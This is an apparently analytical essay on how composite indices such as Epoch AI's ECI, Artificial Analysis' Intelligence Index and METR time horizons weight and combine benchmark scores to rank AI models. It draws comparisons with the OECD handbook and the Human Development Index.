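Testing whole projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, deals with much of this, because one bad step can make the result unacceptable. METR also avoids tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, and it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long they take in total. But long projects are expensive to collect and grade, so an index will contain fewer of them and its scores will be noisier.

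A different formula can also allow for dependence between tasks. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, which lowers the result when they are uneven. In the example, 80^0.6 × 30^0.4 gives 54 instead of 60. If either score were zero, the index would be zero, which makes sense for two essential steps in one job but not for two unrelated occupations. The right formula depends on how closely the tasks are connected, which can't be determined from test scores alone.

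Wage bills also change once AI starts doing the work. Suppose AI cuts the cost of everything the model can do by 90%, while the amount of work stays the same. Spending on the first group falls from 600 to 168 and on the second from 400 to 292. With these new weights, the same scores of 80 and 30 give an index of 48. The index has fallen by 12 points because the work the model can do now carries less weight, although the model's abilities haven't changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a similar effect across the whole economy, in which spending can shift towards essential work that is hard to automate.

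The usual way to keep later wage changes from affecting the index is to fix its weights in a base year, as statisticians do for many price indices. An index weighted by 2026 wage bills would show how much of employers' 2026 wage spending went to work that a model can do. This works well for measuring progress over a few years, but current wage bills are more useful for deciding which remaining work to automate next. Neither set of weights counts work that nobody pays for today, such as research that would be too expensive without AI.

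## Reporting several scores instead of one

A weighted average, an estimated scale and a time horizon all give each model a single number, so two models with opposite strengths can get the same value. Some researchers prefer to publish a profile with a separate score for each skill. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two models with nearly equal Chatbot Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, but very different strengths across eight skills.

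The ADeLe Team, a group that promotes a method of AI evaluation, argues that anyone who relies on an overall score assumes the model will face much the same conditions in use as in testing. That assumption was reasonable for specialised systems, but people now use one language model for many kinds of work.

Recent models provide more examples. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Even the score on a single test can hide a trade-off. On AA-Briefcase, the test of office projects, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with better analysis but worse presentation (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

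Profiles clearly exist. Whether an index can ignore them depends on how much of the variation in scores they explain.

### Principal components and factor analysis

Suppose many models have taken one test in mathematics and one in programming, and we convert the results to z-scores so that both tests have the same spread. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If the two tests are positively correlated, this is the plain sum, which measures how good a model is overall. The second component is the difference between the two scores, which measures whether a model is better at mathematics or at programming.

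With a correlation of r, the first component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation and the second explains (1 − r)/2. If r is 0.8, they explain 90% and 10%.

For K tests that all correlate equally with one another, the formula becomes:

share explained by the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

When every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 75% of the variation for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for forty. A percentage from a study of five benchmarks is therefore not comparable with one from a study of forty.

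Factor analysis separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each one:

score = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on the shared factor. If the loading is 0.9, the factor explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in that test, and the other 19% comes from luck or from a skill that no other test measures. Principal component analysis doesn't separate these two parts of the variation, so a single odd test can strongly influence a component. Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis for that reason.

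Researchers can't use either method to determine which skills are the real ones. "Overall level" and "mathematics minus programming" describe a model as completely as "mathematics" and "programming" do, and fit the scores equally well, so someone has to choose between the two pairs.

### Evidence for one dominant factor

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in programming as to its rank on another mathematics test. The ECI's correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some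 of that agreement is automatic because the ECI is calculated from the same scores.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will rank below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of newer models being better at everything. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Krakauer then subtracted each benchmark's average rise in scores over time, leaving only how far each model was above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77%. This is strong evidence that the general factor reflects more than improvement over time, though 19 models is a small sample.

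Larger collections also have a simple structure. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two numbers per model and two per benchmark were enough to approximate a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. One of the two numbers may reflect only how easy the benchmark is, rather than a separate skill, unless researchers first subtract each benchmark's average score. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) found that three components accounted for about 95% of a table of ratings from head-to-head comparisons in several task categories.

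Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The 64% figure comes from four models, and with so few, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

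### What the dominant factor may represent

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters when using an index to predict performance on a new kind of task, because in the contingent world a high score doesn't guarantee skill at anything the developer hasn't worked on.

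The factor may instead mostly measure model size. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) studied results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several separate capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than capabilities estimated using observational scaling laws.

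*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using answers to individual questions. The structure that predicted best had one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Given one correct and one incorrect answer that it had not seen, it rated the correct one as more likely to be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone.

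A structure with six unrelated factors and no general factor also reached 95%, but it fit the correlations between questions worst of the six structures. The general factor is therefore needed to explain why benchmarks agree, and the specific factors help predict how a model will do on any one benchmark.

### Where models differ

Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI data found a first component that explained about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It had positive weights on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as the computer-use test OSWorld (0.35). Its weights were negative on vision tests, such as VideoMME (−0.35), and on the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26).

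The five highest-scoring models on this component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so Epoch AI took the pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world. The analysis had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

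The pattern also appears in Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model needs at least two scores in that field. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

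Whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher depends on which of these indices is used. Lee gave Astra a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that relied on the general index, where Astra led by two points, would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's strength in software is also long-standing, appearing in most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI.

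The domain indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software. If mathematical skill advanced twice as fast as everything else, the fit would still match each new mathematics benchmark's difficulty to the general ECI of the models that reached 50% on it. Math-ECI would therefore keep rising at about the same pace as the general index.

Researchers usually find more skills when they look for them. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and settled on eight skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tests with the same format did not always depend on the same skill. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA depended mainly on reasoning and TriviaQA on finding evidence in a text.

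The number eight depends on the rule for how many components to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept components with a size above 1 and required them to explain 85% of the variation in total. The average component has a size of 1, so even random scores would produce some that pass the first test. Epoch AI and Krakauer used a stricter test, comparing their components with those from random data, which is one reason they found fewer.

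Benchmarks can also be mapped without naming the skills they measure. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* uses Epoch AI's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks, and places two benchmarks close together if the same models do well on both.

Work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, has moved in the same direction. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimate several skills for each model:

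skill = the model family's starting level + the gain from size and training data

Each model family, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2, has its own starting level in every skill. The gain from extra size or data differs between skills but is the same for all families. On 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separate patterns for each skill described the results better than a single scaling law. To give each skill a clear meaning, Cai and colleagues chose anchor benchmarks in advance and assumed each measured only one skill. A model's skill profile therefore depends partly on their judgement of what those benchmarks test.

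### Why people and models don't fit on one axis

Models differ much less from one another than they do from people. On a single scale, a test-taker with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If average people beat a model at visual puzzles, the scale must also rank them above it in graduate-level science.

Suppose a person scores 90% on a puzzle test and 30% on a science test, and a model scores 30% and 90%. A single scale can fit the puzzle scores perfectly by placing the person above the model. Its closest fit to the science scores is then a prediction of 60% for both, which treats the science test as unrelated to capability and is wrong by 30 points each time. Separate axes for puzzles and science can fit all four scores.

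The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it added groups of people to the data of Ho and colleagues as if they were AI models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people got a higher capability estimate than experts. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for humans but were hard for AI for a long time, so their high scores led to a high capability estimate. Skilled people from other fields had mostly taken hard science tests, and they scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below random guessing.

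Missing data caused part of the reversal. When the researchers filled some gaps with their own estimates, most of the expert groups again outscored average people.

For their main results, they removed eight benchmarks that people find easy, which produced a sensible order:

| Group | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
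| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

Most human groups' values are based on only two to four scores. Removing the easy tests also removes much of the evidence of what people do better than AI. The table is a reasonable comparison on technical exams, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 was generally more capable than an expert.

People and models can also find different parts of the same task hard. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a memory test that involved opening boxes to find hidden tokens. The hard part for people was remembering their earlier moves. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of those moves. The models always had that record but had trouble using the information they were given, and several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. Adding a text description, which contained no new information,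 raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

### A scale with four axes

In September 2026, the researchers who had added people to the single scale published a Bayesian model with four axes. Every test-taker, human or AI, has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and every benchmark has four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is the same S-curve as in the ECI, and g is the score from random guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

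They named the axes after looking at which benchmarks depended on each one most purely:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous science) | Above every human group |
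| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because no frontier model has taken the tests |

AI models' lead over human experts in science partly reflects breadth of knowledge. On the WMDP chemistry questions, experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 43%, compared with 81% for the best AI model. Such a broad exam is a poor guide to who would do better research.

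Four axes predicted the scores much better than one. The researchers left out each score in turn and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. The total log probability was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a margin of error of 33. But this test included people and the benchmarks they find easy, which a single axis is bound to fit badly. The gain would probably be smaller for AI models alone.

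The data are too sparse to determine four axes on their own. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker. When the researchers made no extra assumptions, different runs produced different axes, so they added two priors. The first requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The second favors solutions in which each new release in a model family is better than the last, though the scores can override this. The runs still produced different axes with only the first prior, but all produced the same axes with both.

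Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, although all ten fit the scores equally well. The best models had probably passed average people in fluid intelligence in the six majority runs, but not in the other four. Those four also put people much lower on the agentic axis, so that AI would soon pass every human group there, whereas in the majority runs it would not pass committees of experts until mid-2027. The data support the existence of several axes better than they support any date for AI overtaking people.

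### Is one number enough to track progress?

Supporters of a single index can reply that the differences between models are small compared with the progress of AI over several years. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI is 24 points above that of GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, so the frontier has risen by about 1.6 points a month. GPT-6 Astra's Math-ECI was 4 points above its general ECI, which is only about two and a half months of progress at that rate.

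The general factor may also be more consistent than the raw scores behind it. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistently scores rise with model size across different architectures, contributors and types of training. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, raw scores reached 0.53 and the general factor 0.97.

Estimating a single capability also requires less data. With about six scores per test-taker, a model with four abilities has about one and a half scores per ability, which is why the four-axis model relied so heavily on its priors. Publishing a general index for the trend, along with domain scores where there are enough tests, makes better use of existing scores.

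This works only as long as the skills keep improving together. If the contingent explanation is right and developers stopped working on one skill, progress in that skill could stall while the general index kept rising because the others were improving.

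## How the published indices rank the same models

Several organisations were still updating general measures of AI capability in late 2026. The table compares five of these measures. The arena rating comes from the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

| Index | What goes in | Weighting | Who runs the tests | Missing scores | Unit | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | Set by the statistical fit | Epoch AI, independent leaderboards and developers | The fit uses the scores that exist; a model needs at least four | Points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | Epoch AI refits the whole scale, so old values can move |
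| Intelligence Index | Nine evaluations | Stated weights | Artificial Analysis | No total, or an estimated one, until the model takes the tests | Points from 0 to 100 | Each major version starts a new series |
| Progress Index | Artificial Analysis' evaluations | Set by the statistical fit | Artificial Analysis | The fit uses the scores that exist | Points on one continuous scale | New tests join the existing scale |
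| Arena rating | Votes on pairs of answers | Each vote counts as a game | Visitors to the website | Shared opponents link models that never met | Elo points | Ratings move as votes arrive |
| Time horizon | Tasks with known human working times | A curve fitted to success and task length | METR | METR has to run the model itself | Minutes or hours of human work | METR adds tasks and re-estimates older models |

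All models with an Intelligence Index total have been scored on the same nine tests, but two models on the ECI may have few tests in common. In early 2026, the ECI drew on 37 benchmarks, and the models listed on *LLM Benchmarks*, a personal website, had scores on 4 to 21 of them, with a median of 8. Epoch AI also leaves benchmarks that produce Elo ratings out of the ECI, while the Elo-rated AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index.

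Besides their indices for particular fields, both organisations now publish one for cybersecurity, and Artificial Analysis has another for coding agents.

### The leaders in October and November 2026

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis published scores for the leading models four days apart in late October:

| Model | ECI (23 October) | Intelligence Index v5 (27 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 58 |
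| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 50 |

The ECI and the Intelligence Index rank the models in the same order, apart from a tie at the top of the ECI. But the reports gave different impressions of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new model. Epoch AI's newsletter described it as Google's closest approach to the frontier since February, three points behind the leaders and level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the Intelligence Index, it was eight points behind.

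Much of that contrast may come from the indices' different scales. GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the ECI and three points behind on the Intelligence Index. At that ratio, Gemini's three-point gap on the ECI would correspond to nine points on the Intelligence Index, slightly more than the actual gap. The ratio is crude because it relies on a rounded one-point difference, but Gemini's results on the two indices may be consistent. A three-point ECI gap is also larger than it looks. When the ECI launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. If that still held, a model three points behind would have a time horizon about a third shorter.

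Test weights and effort settings also affect the gap. Gemini had the highest score of any model on AutomationBench-AA, 78%, but that test makes up only 5% of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini at its "high" effort setting and the other three at "max". Effort can change a score substantially, as with Claude Opus 5.5, which gets 35 at low effort and 58 at max.

The indices differ only slightly over first place. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index by one point, while Epoch AI's revised method ranked GPT-6 Astra first.

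In November, two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places on the ECI and ranked first and second, respectively, on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Opus had gained a point since October although the model hadn't changed, probably because Artificial Analysis had regraded the physics answers.

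Despite that five-point gain, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's Coding Agent Index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

Human judges can also prefer a different model from the one an index ranks higher. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index, but Astra led by 1318 to 1271 in AA-3D, where people rate interactive 3D scenes. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Astra should win about 57% of their head-to-head comparisons. METR's time horizon is less useful for ordering the leaders because several recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and the estimates have wide uncertainty ranges.

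### How changing the tests changes the gaps

The Intelligence Index changed three times in less than a week in early September, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* from the Turkish public news channel TRT Haber. When version 4.2 came out on 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3, released three days later, replaced two of the tests, and the two models tied at 53. Astra had the best score of any model on both new tests, according to Artificial Analysis.

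Version 5 had a larger effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was about to become the leading open-weight model. Kimi scored 55 on version 4.3.2 and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported on 24 October in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi had overtaken GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, Kimi scored 46 on version 5 and Astra scored 57.

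Kimi's distance from the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. Multiplying each difference in scores by the test's weight shows where the 12 points come from:

| Test | Change in version 5 | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | New | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
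| HLE-Diamond | Replaced an older version | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Replaced an older version | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| Five other tests | Kept, one with revised questions | 50% | – | – | About 1 point or less |

The announcement doesn't give Kimi's exact FrontierCode score, but the best open-weight model on that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, so Kimi scored no higher. The two new tests therefore account for at least 6.5 of the 12 points, and the two replacements for another 4.7.

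The nine-point *increase* in the gap came almost entirely from the half of the index that changed. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the five other tests had at least as much weight before, so they could not have widened the gap unless their scores changed. One of them, AA-Omniscience, got revised questions, but its scores stayed mostly in line with the old ones. The replacement tests and weight contribute about 11 points to the new gap. If Claude Opus 5.5 also led version 4.3, the tests and weight they replaced had contributed only about two points to the old one.

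The kind of work tested seems to matter at least as much as whether the test is public. Kimi has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general command-line work, but falls far behind on the scientific version. Epoch AI says some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models train harder for well-known public tests, which could make the gap smaller on those tests than on private ones. The scores don't fit this explanation very well. The largest known gap, 31 points, is on HLE-Diamond, which is public, while Kimi is only 16 points behind on the private physics problems.

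Other measures give the gap as time instead of points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which draws on the Progress Index, reports that Kimi took 93 days to match an earlier closed model. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model before Kimi's weights came out, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, compared with 171 for the leaders. A time lag is easier to interpret than a gap of 3 or 12 points, but it still depends on which skills the index covers.

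Measuring ability in a unit from outside the tests, such as human working time, doesn't prevent such shifts. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ratio of Claude's horizon to GPT-5's fell from about 2.1 to 1.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

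### Why high correlations say little about the top five

Published correlations between capability measures are high. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates correlate at 0.92 with METR's log time horizons. Zhu fitted one scale with and without suspect benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions.

These figures mostly reflect easy comparisons, such as those between a leading model and one from three years earlier. The formula for rank correlation shows how little the top places count:

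rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose two indices rank 300 models identically, except that one has the top five in reverse order. Those five models' places differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 40. The Spearman rank correlation across all 300 models is still 0.99999, but for the top five alone it is −1.

Ordinary measurement error has a similar effect. Suppose two indices measure the same capability in the same units, each with its own random error of about 2 points. If capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, the indices will correlate at 15² / (15² + 2²), or 0.98. The five best ECI scores in October had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. If true capability varied that little, the correlation would fall to 0.33.

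If two models are really one point apart, the indices in this example would agree on their order only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They would almost always agree on models 20 points apart, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Real indices share some benchmarks, so their errors are partly the same, which makes them agree more often without making either more accurate.

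### Which index to use

The ECI and the Progress Index are the best choices for tracking progress over several years. The ECI includes more kinds of tests, while the Progress Index relies on one firm's evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at its best effort setting. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, one contributor preferred the ECI to METR's time horizons for measuring general capability because the ECI uses much more data, and the data is more varied. Another noted that a higher ECI requires progress on tests that are hard for other models, whereas a longer time horizon requires more consistent success on long coding tasks. Time horizons are therefore better for judging how large a software job to give an agent, provided the job has clear instructions and a result that is easy to check.

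The Intelligence Index is more useful for choosing a model today, especially for its separate test scores and costs. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 but cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus, and many buyers would care more about that saving than the three points. For work in one field, a narrower index is a better guide, as the coding results for GPT-6.2 show. An arena rating is useful for a product whose success depends on which answers people prefer, though people may prefer a wrong answer.

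None of these indices can reliably rank two leading models whose scores are only a point or two apart. Epoch AI's probabilities at least show this uncertainty. A buyer choosing between two such models would do better to try both on a sample of the actual work.

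## What other composite indicators show about weights

Economists and statisticians have argued about weights for decades, because they combine figures such as income, life expectancy and research output into rankings of countries and universities. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It recommends ten steps:

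1. Define what the index should measure.
2. Choose the indicators.
3. Decide how to treat missing data.
4. Study how the indicators correlate.
5. Normalize them.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how much the results depend on these choices.
8. Break the index down into its parts again.
9. Compare it with other measures.
10. Present the results.

The weights can come from a statistical model, from experts who each divide 100 points among the indicators, or from an opinion poll. The OECD considers them value judgements whatever the method. It tried several methods on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, using eight indicators for 23 countries. Norway came 12th with equal weights, 16th when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs, and 5th when each country got the weights that suited it best.

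Artificial Analysis weights each capability in its indices for law, healthcare and other fields in proportion to how often it appears in real tasks for that field, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Readers can see this rule and dispute it, since the most common tasks in a job aren't always the most important.

### Stated and effective weights

Suppose an index gives two tests a weight of 50% each:

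| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 71 | 70.5 |
| C | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| D | 50 | 73 | 61.5 |
| E | 40 | 74 | 57 |

Test 2 ranks the models in exactly the opposite order from test 1, but it doesn't affect the final ranking because its scores span only 4 points, while those on test 1 span 40. A test's effective weight is the share of the variation in the final index that it produces. If two tests had these spreads but were uncorrelated, the effective weights would be 99% for the test with the wider spread and 1% for the other.

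A benchmark's effective weight falls as the benchmark saturates. The ten best models on GPQA Diamond are within 2.3 points of one another, so with a stated weight of 10% the test could separate them by at most 0.23 index points. Removing easy questions raises the effective weight. Artificial Analysis left out 30 physics problems, which probably almost doubled the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in that subject. Physics would then count almost twice as much in comparing them as it would with the full test at the same stated weight.

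Converting scores to z-scores makes their spreads equal, but correlations between the scores still affect their effective weights. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who assigns equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when rating staff. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The effective weights are then 23% for publications and 39% for each of the others. An AI index with one science test and two similar coding tests would have the same kind of imbalance.

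They also examined six real indices. For each component, they estimated the percentage by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were the same for everyone. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because the components overlap.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Opinions of academics | 40% | 81% |
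| | Citations per faculty member | 20% | 38% |
| | Teacher-student ratio | 20% | 21% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income | 33% | 84% |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 29% | 67% |
| | Sustainable world | 29% | 9% |

In the university ranking, citations had nearly twice the influence of the teacher-student ratio despite having the same stated weight. In the Human Development Index, income had three times the stated weight of school enrolment but almost the same influence. The index's four components correlated at 0.74 on average, and Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

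AI benchmarks are about as closely related. Epoch AI found median correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between them. Changing the weights will therefore mostly affect how the leading models rank, because their scores are close together.

Adjusting the stated weights doesn't always solve the problem. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each component its intended influence in five of the indices. Four of the five needed at least one negative weight, which could mean, for example, lowering a university's score for doing better on a component. Positive weights were enough only for the Sustainable Society Index, where the weight on "sustainable world" would rise from 29% to 41% and the weight on "sustainable use of resources" would fall to 16%.

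### Weights estimated from data

The ECI has no stated weights, but some benchmarks still influence it more than others. Under Epoch AI's Bayesian method, if a score is not too close to 0% or 100%, the effect of one extra point on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to:

slope / noise²

If ARC-AGI and WeirdML had the same noise level, a point on ARC-AGI would count about 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML, because ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. If ARC-AGI had twice the noise of WeirdML, a point on it would count only a quarter as much as before, which is less than a point on WeirdML. The formula doesn't include difficulty, which matters mainly when models have taken different tests, since 50% on a harder test implies a higher capability.

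The handbook covers the unobserved components model, which is similar to the ECI. It treats each indicator as a linear function of one hidden quantity plus noise, whereas the ECI uses an S-curve. As in the ECI, noisier indicators get less weight. The OECD warns that when countries have data on different indicators, the weights also differ between countries, and their values may not be comparable. The same concern applies to the ECI because few models have taken the same set of tests.

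Paruolo and colleagues criticise another statistical method, principal component analysis, because its weights don't reflect what the builders of an index consider important. One index of market regulation switched from it to a simpler, more transparent method. Their criticism also largely applies to the ECI. A benchmark for a rare but valuable skill may agree poorly with the others, in which case it will count as noisy and have little influence on the fit. This is reasonable for measuring what the benchmarks have in common, but not for measuring how useful a model is.

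Even when the weights are estimated, someone must still choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI says that the general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so skill in that field has almost no direct effect on it. To build a separate cyber index, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. That would make the hidden value judgement in choosing benchmarks much easier to see and dispute.

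### Trade-offs in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2010, it replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in income always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in health. With a geometric mean, percentage changes matter instead, so the same gain raises a country's score more in an area where it does badly. In an example from UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025), Benin has 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Its HDI, which is a geometric mean, is 0.515, while an arithmetic mean would give 0.525.

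In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, objected to the index's new formula. The formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. It also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

The current formula's treatment of life expectancy shows the problem. The table shows how much average yearly income would have to rise to make up for losing one year of life expectancy in hypothetical poor and rich countries.

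| Country | Average income | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | $500 | 60 | $54 | $21 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $408 | $364 |
| Rich country | $60,000 | 83 | $6,433 | $6,521 |

Most of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from UNDP's use of the logarithm of income, which makes an extra dollar count for more in a poor country. The geometric mean widens the gap. In the poor country, income growth of about 4% offsets the loss of a year of life, compared with 11% under the arithmetic mean. Ravallion warned that a country's HDI could therefore rise even as its health system collapsed.

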